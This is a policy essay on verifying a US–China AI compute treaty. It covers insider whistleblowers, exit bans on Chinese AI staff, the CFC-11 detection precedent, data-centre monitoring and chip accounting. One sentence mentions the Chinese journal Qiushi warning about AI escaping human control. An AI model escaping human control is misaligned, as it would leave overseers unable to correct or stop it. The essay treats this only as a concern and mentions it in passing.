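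The commentary ends with the Cold War, when American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases but did not read each other's mail. The missile treaty of 1987 became possible only after both governments gave up on unlimited access. That precedent supports a narrower arrangement, in which inspectors stay at declared data centres, count the chips, seal the spare ones and compare power use with the training log. They could check a compute ceiling at those sites without reading company messages, but not a ban on AI designing its own successors, which would require knowing what the researchers were working on.

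## Insiders who might report a violation

An engineer who had worked on a forbidden training run could tell foreign inspectors about a building they didn't know about. Insiders could also disclose work that leaves little physical trace, such as research on AI that designs its own successors. Many proposals for verifying compliance with AI agreements therefore rely on employees to report violations. In China, anyone who did so would risk prison, and surveillance would make the attempt hard to hide. But documents have leaked from closely guarded parts of the Chinese state, so Beijing could never be sure that everyone on a secret project would keep quiet.

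### How many people can keep a secret

Suppose *n* people know about a secret project and each independently reports it with probability *p*. The chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each of 500 people independently has a probability *p* of talking, the chance that at least one talks is 99% when *p* is 0.01, 39% when *p* is 0.001 and 5% when *p* is 0.0001. When *p* is small, this chance depends almost entirely on *p* times the number of people. Making each person ten times less likely to talk therefore protects a secret about as well as removing nine-tenths of the staff.

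*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts the people whom developers had publicly credited with work on three well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. If each person had a 0.001 chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 25%, 41% and 71% respectively. In the earlier example, it took a chance of about 25% to deter cheating. The lists probably leave out many people who could report something, such as data-centre builders and suppliers' staff.

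Many people who work on a project don't know enough to recognise a violation. An engineer who makes one part of the code faster may not know how large the whole run is. Baker and colleagues point out that such people may still know facts that contradict their employer's declarations. A technician who replaced failed chips in March could expose a false claim that the building was idle that month, even without knowing what the chips were computing.

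AI may reduce the number of potential informants. If it did enough of the engineering to cut the staff from 500 to 50, the chance of a report at *p* = 0.001 would fall from 39% to 5%. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A cheating laboratory would need a person to remove that training, and that person could also report the violation.

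The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme gives some idea of how low *p* can be in a closed state. The Soviet government signed the treaty banning these weapons in 1972 and then greatly expanded its work on them, much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed some 30,000 people at its peak. Vladimir Pasechnik, the first senior scientist to tell the West, did so in 1989, about 15 years after Biopreparat began, when his superiors let him travel to France on business.

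One defection among Biopreparat's 30,000 employees in 15 years is about two per million employees per year. At that rate, a project with 500 staff would have a 0.1% chance of exposure in a year. Most Biopreparat employees knew little about its purpose, though. If only 1,000 knew enough to report it, a project with 500 informed staff would have a 3% chance a year. A single case can't establish the rate, but both figures are far below what deterrence would require.

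### Shared fear

The formula also assumes that people decide independently, which is unlikely when they all fear the same police. Suppose that on nine projects out of ten, the staff believe that any informant would be caught, so nobody talks. On the tenth, they see a safe way to report, and each person uses it with probability 0.01. The average value of *p* is still 0.001, but the chance that someone on a 500-person project reports falls from 39% to about 10%.

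Surveillance can also stop a report from arriving. If each of the 500 had a 1% chance of trying to report but the police intercepted nine attempts out of ten, the chance of a report getting through would fall from 99% to 39%. The chance would probably fall further, because the first arrest would frighten everyone else.

Real-name phone accounts and unencrypted messaging make it easy for the police to trace an informant. Encryption would not solve this, even if the informant could get it past the national internet filter. Baker and colleagues note that tools such as Tor, which hides who is communicating with whom, do not protect people whose screens are on camera or whose computers are already compromised.

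Colleagues are a risk too. Since 2015, the MSS has run a national hotline, 12339, for reporting threats to state security. Under rules from 2022, the most valuable tips can earn 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) or more. An engineer who asks a colleague whether a training run looks illegal is therefore giving that colleague information they could report for a reward.

An informant who leaves China may still have family there. Gulchehra Hoja, a Uyghur journalist in Washington, reported on the detention camps in Xinjiang for Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government. She said that the Chinese authorities detained more than 20 of her relatives in early 2018. An AI engineer might not face anything so severe, but would have to consider that possibility before talking.

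### Passports and exit bans

Beijing has made it steadily harder for leading AI staff to leave the country. In March 2025 it reportedly advised AI executives against travelling to the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that officials worried that technical information would leak and that Washington would detain executives as bargaining chips. DeepSeek staff began surrendering their passports at about the same time.

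By May 2026, advice about travel had become a requirement for some people. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad if the government considered them strategically important. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) notes that academics and executives of state-owned companies had faced such controls for years, but that extending them to private companies was new. It was unclear whether the restrictions depended on seniority or role.

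In September the authorities extended the controls to some spouses and children, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that some families need permission even for short trips and that Beijing plans to cover more people over time. The summary also says the rule is not a blanket ban and may not apply to every restricted employee's family.

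Living abroad offered limited protection to the founders of Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore. Meta had bought the company for $2 billion in 2025. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao to Beijing, questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave China, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). They could still travel within the country, according to The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*.

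In April Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase. By August, with the separation under way, Xiao was telling staff that he expected to return to Singapore soon, according to Now Finance's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*. In October Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) reported that the authorities had lifted the travel restriction on Xiao and Manus had raised more than $500 million. Neither founder was a whistleblower, and the dispute was about a sale, but officials could keep them from leaving China without convicting them of anything, and relented once the sale was being undone.

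A regulation on leaving and entering China, in force since 15 September 2026, gives officials a broader written power to stop citizens from leaving. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), applies to citizens who break export control or technology transfer rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. It sets no time limit on these bans. Article 6 requires officials to give a person written reasons and explain how to challenge a ban, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Under that exception, an engineer could first learn of a ban at the airport and not be told the reason.

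The CAC said the rules targeted people involved in illegal cross-border activity and would not affect ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, 宋 and 管 (2026), write in *841 号令深度解读* that the regulation creates no general requirement to get permission to leave. The approvals that AI staff reportedly need therefore seem to rest on other instructions, which may not be public. Separate outbound investment rules, in force since July, also restrict sending technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

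Beijing seems mainly to want to keep technology and talent away from American companies, and nothing in these reports suggests that it was thinking about people who might report treaty violations. The controls would still make it harder for them to do so. Pasechnik could defect because his government let him attend a business meeting, and a senior researcher at DeepSeek might not get permission to go to one. A technician who maintains the cooling system probably faces fewer restrictions but also knows less.

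### Li Wenliang

Li Wenliang, the best-known Chinese whistleblower, became one unintentionally. On 30 December 2019 Li, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, told a private WeChat group of former classmates that seven people from a local seafood market had SARS. He had seen a laboratory report that Ai Fen, the head of the hospital's emergency department, had passed to another doctor. Li asked the group to warn their families but not to spread the message. Within hours, screenshots showing his name were circulating online.

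Li's hospital questioned him the next day. On 1 January Wuhan police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours about the outbreak, and state television repeated the news. On 3 January the police made Li sign a letter admitting that he had made false statements and disturbed public order. He went back to work, caught the virus from a patient and died on 7 February, aged 33.

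Signing a letter is a mild punishment, but the broadcast warned doctors across China that discussing the outbreak was dangerous. It could simultaneously make thousands of people less willing to report, so their decisions can't be treated as independent. The police also identified Li easily, although he had posted in a private group and named no patients.

The authorities later partly reversed themselves. After widespread public anger at Li's death, which censors tried to contain, investigators from Beijing found that the police had acted improperly. Wuhan police withdrew the letter and apologised to his family in March 2020, and the province named him a martyr in April. Censors also failed to suppress the story completely. When they deleted a magazine interview with Ai that March, readers reposted it in Morse code, emoji and other disguises. Li's case shows that Chinese officials can be embarrassed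 into defending a whistleblower, though they defended Li only after he had become famous and died.

### Nobody to take the story to

An engineer with evidence of a forbidden run also needs someone to check it, publish it or give legal advice. In *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*, Yaqiu Wang (2026) argues that China has largely dismantled the groups that could provide this help. Under Xi, the state has crushed independent organisations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists. AI policy there faces little open opposition from digital rights groups, unions or investigative journalists.

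Wang writes that Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticised face recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019. When she later warned that a proposed national internet identity system would expand state control, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her. Censors have also removed articles that asked whether China was becoming an "AI island" or urged the government to allow foreign AI tools.

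In a KPMG survey that Wang cites, 69% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Wang attributes the lack of public objection partly to state control and warns American negotiators not to mistake it for consent. Some of the enthusiasm is probably real, since Wang also describes Chinese users as pragmatic about useful, cheap tools. But people who rarely see a policy criticised may think better of it, and a survey can't measure the size of that effect.

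Wang's argument is about public debate and needs some adjustment to apply to treaty violations. Chinese people can discuss job losses and scams caused by AI, and a court recently ruled that AI taking over a man's work was not a valid reason for his company to fire him. Now that *Qiushi* warns about AI escaping human control, a scientist can probably say the same. Accusing a particular laboratory of breaking an international agreement with the help of officials would be much more dangerous.

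Foreign journalists are a partial substitute, but in 2020 Beijing expelled more than a dozen American reporters after Washington cut the number of Chinese state media staff in the United States. That left engineers with fewer correspondents to approach, and the police can watch those who remain.

### Protected reporting

Baker and colleagues propose a formal programme that would make reporting a routine part of employees' work. The company would regularly send relevant staff to an office near the laboratory, which inspectors would have physically secured for this purpose. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that observers couldn't tell who had reported a violation. Employees could read their employer's declarations on a computer in the office while both sides supervised, though neither side could see the screen. They could then tell the inspectors whether anything was false,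 within agreed limits that protected the company's code and models.

Such visits could matter more than the number of people who know the secret. If 100 employees each had a 0.01 chance of reporting during a private visit, the chance of at least one report would be 63%. If 500 employees without that protection each had a 0.0001 chance, it would be 5%.

The programme works only if the suspected government sends the right people. Inspectors could compare the list of employees with published papers and social media, and an impostor might confess. But a secret team at a military institute would not be on the list. Acting on a report could also expose its source, particularly if only six people had known the information. Inspectors might have to look for other evidence first, leaving them less time to respond.

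| Measure | Does it need Beijing's cooperation? | Main weakness in China |
|---|---|---|
| Regular private visits to inspectors | Yes | Officials can leave people off the list or coach them |
| Legal protection for informants | Yes | Prosecutors can charge them with something else |
| Online reporting line run from abroad | No | Police can monitor devices and block access |
| Cash rewards | Not to offer them | Sudden wealth attracts attention |
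| Asylum | Not to grant it | The informant has to leave, and relatives may stay behind |
| Recruitment by foreign intelligence | No | The MSS specialises in catching such people |

Even professional intelligence officers have struggled to communicate secretly with sources in China. *The New York Times* reported in 2017 that the Chinese authorities had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012. American investigators disagreed about whether the cause was a traitor or a compromised communications system. An engineer who knew this history would have good reason to doubt a treaty inspector's promise of secure communication.

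Financial rewards work well in some settings. The American securities regulator pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects with their help, and paid out about $600 million in 2023, according to Baker and colleagues. But rewards also attract false reports. If ten honest laboratories each had 500 employees, and each employee had a 0.0001 chance of making a false allegation, the chance of at least one false allegation would be 39%. Baker and colleagues would therefore pay only for independently confirmed reports.

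An agreement that only limits training compute would depend less on insiders than one that also bans research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes stopping both training runs above 10²⁴ operations and research that could lead to superintelligence. Compliance with the training limit would be checked mostly by tracking and monitoring chips, and compliance with the research ban through methods that include interviews and whistleblowers. A researcher can improve an algorithm with only a few chips, so if insiders stayed silent, the research ban would be much harder to check than the training limit.

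### Rewards at home and leaks abroad

China already encourages some employees to report their employers. In 2019 the State Council told regulators to set up systems for "whistleblowers" and company insiders, with large rewards and strict protection for those who exposed serious violations. Under rules in force since December 2021, the market regulator can pay informants up to 1 million yuan (about $150,000) per case, with more generous rewards for insiders than for others.

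Beijing could extend these rewards to reports of undeclared training runs, which would help it catch companies that exceeded the ceiling without permission. It could also share the number of reports and their outcomes with treaty partners. But an engineer would have little reason to report a run that the state might have ordered, because reporting a state project to the state would only identify the engineer as unreliable.

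Information about state projects has still reached foreigners. In November 2019 *The New York Times* published material from 403 pages of internal documents on the mass detention of Muslims in Xinjiang, which it had received from a member of the Chinese political establishment. In February 2024 somebody posted hundreds of files from i-Soon, a Shanghai company that hacked foreign targets for the police and the MSS. The files included staff complaints about low pay. In September 2025 more than 100,000 documents leaked from Geedge Networks, a company that builds and exports internet censorship systems.

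Chinese surveillance failed to protect the secrets of i-Soon and Geedge, whose employees presumably knew better than most people how it worked. It isn't known whether insiders or hackers leaked the companies' files, so the leaks don't prove that anyone blew the whistle. The Xinjiang documents are a clearer example, but they came out more than two years after mass detentions began, when satellite images and former detainees had already revealed the camps. In Gan's model of an AI pause, the response window was 12 months at most, so a leak that slow would come too late.

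Insiders at American AI companies have weak protection too. Baker and colleagues list suppressing whistleblowers among the failings of leading AI companies. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after former employees talked to a journalist. The California law that sets deadlines for reporting AI incidents also protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks, but mainly those whose job is to manage such risks.

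These employees risked money and careers, and they could turn to reporters, lawyers and members of Congress. Their advantage over Chinese insiders would shrink if the American government were running the forbidden project. A court sentenced Reality Winner, an intelligence contractor, to more than five years in prison for sending a single classified report to a news website. An engineer who told inspectors, some of them Chinese, about a classified American training run could expect prosecution under the Espionage Act. The United States would have to decide whether to exempt its own treaty informants from that law before asking China to protect informants there.

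## Detecting violations from outside China

Foreign governments can detect violations without an insider's help. In 2018 American scientists reported that somebody was making a banned gas, and scientists later used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of it to eastern China, without needing Beijing's permission. AI training releases nothing as distinctive, but it requires thousands of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, and outsiders can look for both.

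### How air samples exposed illegal factories

Manufacturers once used CFC-11, a gas, in fridges and foam insulation. It destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, so the members of the Montreal Protocol, a treaty signed in 1987, agreed to end production by 2010. After that, governments reported total production of less than 500 tonnes a year, compared with about 350,000 tonnes a year at the 1980s peak. Old foam still leaks CFC-11, but as the amount left in the foam shrank, the amount in the atmosphere should have fallen a little faster each year.

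NOAA, the US atmospheric agency, samples the air at 12 remote sites. Its paper *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) reports that the concentration of CFC-11 fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only 1.1 a year between 2015 and 2017, when scientists had expected 2.5. Annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000. Leaks from old foam could explain this only if the leakage rate had doubled in ten years. From 2013, polluted air reaching Hawaii also carried extra CFC-11, which scientists used wind records to trace to eastern Asia.

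To identify the country, researchers used stations closer to the source, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. When the concentration at Gosan jumps, the gas probably came from upwind. Computer models use weather data to reconstruct each plume's path, and researchers then look for the map of emissions that best reproduces all the readings. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* describes this work in the researchers' own words.

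*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park et al., 2019) estimated that eastern China emitted 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with a standard deviation of 3,000 tonnes. Most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. It accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise in emissions, and the study did not identify the source of the rest.

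Beijing disputed this finding while closing illegal factories. In June 2018 the UN's environment programme (UNEP, 2018) noted that *The New York Times* and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had pointed to eight Chinese factories. The next month, Chinese officials demolished two illegal factories, one of them hidden behind a seafood workshop, according to the Chinese government's account in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). They then inspected 1,172 companies and fined six. In May 2019 the environment ministry said that national inspections and domestic data did not support the new study (Zhao and Zhou, *China Denies Role in Increased Emissions of Banned Ozone-Depleting Gas*, 2019). That month, officials destroyed a third illegal factory.

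The inspections had found much less CFC-11 than the air samples implied. Officials reported about 43 finished tonnes at the three factories, while the stations' samples implied an extra 7,000 tonnes a year. The Chinese embassy in London said in a letter, quoted in the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Illegal CFC-11 production*, that inspectors had checked 19 foam companies and found CFC-11 at only one, with six still under investigation. Cooling Post, a trade news site, describes a later case in which one company had illegally bought and used 849.5 tonnes.

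The illegal production then largely stopped. Estimates from the same two stations, published in 2021, put eastern China's 2019 emissions at about 5,000 tonnes, plus or minus 1,000. That was 10,000 tonnes a year less than in 2014–2017, and no more than before the increase began. The damage to the ozone layer was small, perhaps because Chinese officials and companies acted once the reports came out. A foreign government that detected a forbidden training run could accept the same outcome, with Beijing rejecting the evidence but still shutting the project down.

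An AI agreement would need faster results, though. About five years passed between the first increase in emissions and the first published finding, while the response window in Gan's model of an AI pause was at most 12 months. The scientists were also lucky that the factories were in the east, since Gosan receives little air from western China. Even in the east, the method can fail. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*, a study of a related gas, found that eastern China could have caused all or none of a recent global increase.

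### What a training run gives off

Scientists could easily identify CFC-11 in the air. It has no natural source, and by 2013 almost nobody was making it legally, so large new emissions pointed to a violation. Heat from a data centre is weaker evidence, because every factory gives off heat and the owner may be using the data centre for something an AI treaty allows.

At 40% of peak speed, a run that reaches the ceiling of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on H200s. Each chip, with its share of the server, network and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so the run uses about 97 gigawatt-hours. The laboratory can use 10,000 chips and draw 14 megawatts for 290 days, or use 50,000 and draw 70 megawatts for 58 days. Both are less than the several hundred megawatts that a large aluminium smelter draws. China used more than 10 million gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, so the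 run would add about 0.001%.

Nobody would notice such a small amount in national statistics, so outsiders would have to look for individual sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines how one state could look for sites in another without its consent, and how the other state could hide them.

| Evidence | What it can show | How a state could hide it |
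|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | The size of a building, its cooling equipment and when construction began | Build underground or inside an existing factory |
| Heat | Roughly how much power the site is using | Pump the heat into a river or lake |
| Electricity use | The most computation the site could have done | Build the data centre at a power plant or disguise its consumption |
| Customs and bank records | Who bought chips and other equipment | Use shell companies, older chips or chips made at home |

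Satellite images have revealed secret projects in China before. In 2021 researchers used commercial images to find more than 100 missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, in Gansu province. A big new data centre would also be easy to spot, and analysts could count the cooling units outside it to estimate an upper limit on its power and therefore on its number of chips. But a 14-megawatt site is small enough to fit inside an ordinary industrial building.

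Governments may also dispute what a building in a photograph is for. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space, and did not admit the violation for six years. The purpose of an AI data centre would be even easier to disguise, because training a forbidden model and answering customers' questions can produce the same amount of heat.

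Power use could also help show whether a data centre is training a model. Chips working on one training run pause and resume together, and Meta's engineers reported that this could change the power use of the data centre training Llama 3 by tens of megawatts in an instant. A data centre handling thousands of unrelated customer requests has a steadier load. But foreign analysts would have to get the data from the Chinese grid, probably by spying, and a laboratory could smooth out the swings with batteries or pointless calculations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to tell what chips are doing from their power use if a well-resourced state wanted to mislead the observer.

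### Counting chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips and their supply chain over searching for secret data centres. A developer can split a training run between several sites, each too small to attract attention, but the run still needs the same total number of chip-hours. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips or the machines and memory needed to produce them. Chip tracking would have to start with a count of existing chips.

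Until Beijing agreed to that, outsiders would have to estimate the number of undeclared chips:

undeclared chips = legal imports + smuggled chips + domestic output − broken or retired chips − declared chips.

The first term is the easiest to estimate, because Nvidia knows what it has sold and to whom. American licences for the H200 therefore make chip accounting easier, though they also add to China's compute. The next two terms are so uncertain that the answer may be of little use.

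In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If each chip were about as fast as an H200, a laboratory with 10,000 of them could reach the ceiling in 290 days, and one with 140,000 could reach it in three weeks. But the chips went to many buyers, and most probably do ordinary commercial work. Still, an analyst who doesn't know whether 10,000 or 200,000 chips are missing can't rule out a forbidden training run.

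Smugglers have also learned to mislead inspectors who count servers. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people connected to Super Micro, an American server maker, with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. They alleged that the group had set up thousands of dummy servers in warehouses to deceive auditors. These inspections took place outside China, in countries where people did not have to fear the MSS.

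Chinese companies don't publish how many AI chips they make. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. That was roughly twice the 2025 figure, which implies about 300,000 for 2025. The two estimates for 2025 differ by 100,000 chips. On paper, a 910C performs about 80% as many operations a second as an H200, so 100,000 of them could reach the ceiling in about 37 days if Huawei's customers could run them as efficiently as H200s.

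Even a good view of a chip factory would not show how many working chips it makes. Suppose it processes 5,000 silicon wafers a month, each with room for 80 large chips. If 30% of the chips work, it produces 120,000 a month, and if 60% work, it produces 240,000. That percentage is one of the most closely guarded secrets of chipmakers everywhere, and Chinese officials could also classify it.

Huawei has also obtained components from abroad. In 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's AI chips and found a part made by TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chip manufacturer. American rules barred TSMC from making such parts for Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million of them for a company acting on Huawei's behalf. TSMC did not know it was supplying Huawei, but examining a single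 purchased chip under a good microscope was enough to expose the violation.

Chinese developers can also train models outside China. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data, then rented about 300 servers there. In March 2026 it reported that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips in Malaysia. Those chips could reach the ceiling in about 36 days without entering China.

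Chinese developers' use of data centres in Malaysia is probably the easiest gap to close, because the Chinese state has much less control over information there. The landlord, the power company and the local regulator could all talk to inspectors, and a treaty could require data centres to report customers who rent more than a certain amount of compute. This requirement would need the host countries' cooperation, and the operators would have to find out who was behind each shell company. The US move in November to restrict Chinese access to these centres may make detection harder if it drives Chinese developers to use smuggled chips in China, where nobody would have to report them.

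### What China publishes

Researchers outside China used to learn a lot from its public databases, including company registers, procurement notices and academic journals. In 2023 several Chinese data providers cut off or restricted foreign subscribers. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that American think-tank studies based on such records, including some about the Chinese military's purchases of AI, had alarmed Chinese officials. By 2025 the newspaper had found that China had stopped publishing hundreds of economic data series. Chinese institutions have also stopped entering their newest and fastest supercomputers in the Top500, an international ranking that requires entrants to report how many operations a second their machines can perform.

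Chinese AI laboratories have often been more open than American ones. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, released in December 2024, says that the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the ceiling. The report also says that the main run took about 2.7 million chip-hours. That matches the operation count if the chips ran at about 35% of their peak speed in the usual number format, which is plausible. Moonshot, a Beijing developer, published enough about its Kimi K2 model in 2025 for outsiders to calculate a similar total, about 3.0 × 10²⁴.

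DeepSeek and Moonshot also released their models' weights, the parameters learned in training. Anyone can count the parameters to confirm a model's size, and test what the model can do. Outsiders cannot confirm the number of training tokens from the weights alone, but a laboratory that reported half the true number would invite questions about how it had trained such a good model on so little data. OpenAI did not publish similar information about GPT-4, so Chinese analysts could not make these checks.

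However, Chinese laboratories publish to attract users and engineers, and they can stop. Alibaba has released the weights of many of its models, but not those of Qwen3-Max, its largest 2025 model. No laboratory would publish a report on a forbidden training run, but its silence might still be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. If 40 of DeepSeek's best-known researchers stopped publishing in the same month, foreign analysts would notice. They might conclude that DeepSeek had begun a secret project, or just that it had become worried about competitors.

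Beijing can learn more about American data centres from public sources than Washington can about Chinese ones. American developers need building permits and electricity connections, which local residents often oppose in public, and listed companies tell investors how much they are spending. Chinese satellites can also photograph the sites. A classified project on a military base would be harder to find, but Chinese analysts would probably rely less on a treaty than American analysts would.

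### A draft treaty based on chips

The 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, would take chip accounting much further. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so China would have to stop its laboratories from carrying out training runs as large as one they have already completed.

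A run at that limit would be almost impossible to find from space. It would take a hundredth of the energy of a run at the 10²⁶ ceiling, so 1,000 H200s could complete it in about 29 days while drawing 1.4 megawatts, no more than a large office building might use. The draft therefore bans groups of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an older Nvidia chip with about the same peak speed as the H200, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

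With 16 H100s, a developer would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only 18 days to reach 10²². The rule on chips would therefore work well against secret runs large enough to be banned outright, but smaller runs that require approval could escape notice. A developer could also illegally connect several groups of 16 in different places, which is one reason the draft would track where all the chips went.

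Intelligence agencies and police forces would locate existing chips using supply records, mandatory reports, electricity data, informants and challenge inspections. Inspectors would then have continuous access to the chips, at least until devices on the chips could do some of the inspectors' work. Chinese police would be good at the search within China because they could order every data centre in the country to report its chips and punish those that lied. But the US government would have to trust that the police had not been told to overlook some chips.

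The draft also supports independent efforts by the United States and China to gather information about each other. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means of verification or deliberately conceal things from them. Wasil and colleagues suggest a similar commitment for AI, which could forbid underground data centres or require cooling units to stay in the open. Washington could then treat concealment as a violation without proving what was inside.

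A promise of this kind would help satellite monitoring more than any other source. The 1972 treaties protected only methods consistent with international law, and nobody understood that to include recruiting spies. China would presumably agree to leave alone the satellites that already pass overhead, but would not exempt people who collect grid data from its Counter-Espionage Law. Beijing would give up less by restoring foreign access to some of the commercial records that China closed in 2023, and this might be more useful to Washington.

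Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but that advances in AI could make it less effective and that governments did not yet have the political will to adopt it. For China, the domestic chip industry may be the bigger problem, because the longer Huawei makes chips without outside monitoring, the more of them inspectors would later have to find.

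### Adding the evidence together

No single source would be reliable enough, but a cheat would have to evade all of them. Suppose satellites have a 50% chance of detecting a forbidden run, electricity data 40% and purchase records 30%. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. If the three sources are independent, the chance that at least one detects the run is

1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.79, or 79%.

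That is more than enough to deter cheating in both earlier examples, which required 25% for a modest gain and 77% for a decisive one.

But the sources are not independent if one decision can defeat several of them. If Beijing put the chips inside an aluminium smelter, it could hide the building from satellites and the power use from anyone reading the meter. That would leave only purchase records, and the chance of detection would fall from 79% to 30%. A government that had decided to cheat would choose a site like this, so 30% is the better guide to a violation by the state. A company acting without Beijing's help would have fewer ways to hide the chips, so 79% might be more accurate.

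Using more sources also produces more false alarms. If each of the three sources wrongly suggested a violation 5% of the time, an honest government would face at least one false alarm about 14% of the time. In the earlier example, that risk would raise the chance of detection needed to deter cheating from 25% to about 36%. China would then have reason to cheat if it could hide everything except its purchases.

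If Washington waited for two sources to agree before accusing anyone, false accusations would fall to less than 1%, but the chance of catching a violation would fall from 79% to 35%, and to zero if Beijing had blinded two of the three sources. A more sensible policy would be to respond to one suspicious sign with a question or a request to visit, and to reserve penalties for cases where the answer was unsatisfactory or the evidence strong. Iraq's experience suggests that Washington should also be careful about what it infers from a refusal.

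### How much certainty is enough

In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept rather than a scientific calculation. The two governments had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that would have required inspectors.

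Opponents of a test ban argued that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. This was technically possible, but it was unclear how practical it would be. Opponents assumed ideal conditions for cheating, while supporters pointed to the difficulties and the risk of getting caught. Daley expects the same dispute over compute. A senator could always describe an underground data centre that satellites might have missed, and satellite imagery could not prove that it didn't exist.

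*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) draws a similar lesson from nuclear weapons. Panda and McKeon, who have both worked on nuclear policy, warn against designing verification around the worst case, because the main obstacles to robust verification have been political. They also distinguish the IAEA's work, which checks that a country is not diverting civilian nuclear material, from arms control between rival states, where the parties agree on what each may observe. A search for hidden Chinese chips is more like the IAEA's work, although two rivals would be conducting it.

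Even imperfect monitoring of Chinese compute could reassure Washington, provided it could rule out the violations that would matter most. Fearing the worst can be more dangerous than relying on imperfect information. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built more of its own in response. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped American intelligence cut its estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 missiles. The photographs did not cover the whole country, but they covered enough to show that the Soviet Union did not have a large lead.

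In the 1980s, the American negotiator Paul Nitze called verification effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side its benefits. By this standard, a Chinese laboratory exceeding the ceiling by 5% would not matter much. A run at ten times the ceiling might matter a great deal, but finishing it in 58 days would take 500,000 H200s drawing 700 megawatts. A site of that size would be very hard to hide, and buying the chips would leave many more traces. Negotiators could therefore set the ceiling some way below the level they feared, so that a violation would have to be large and fairly visible before it became dangerous.

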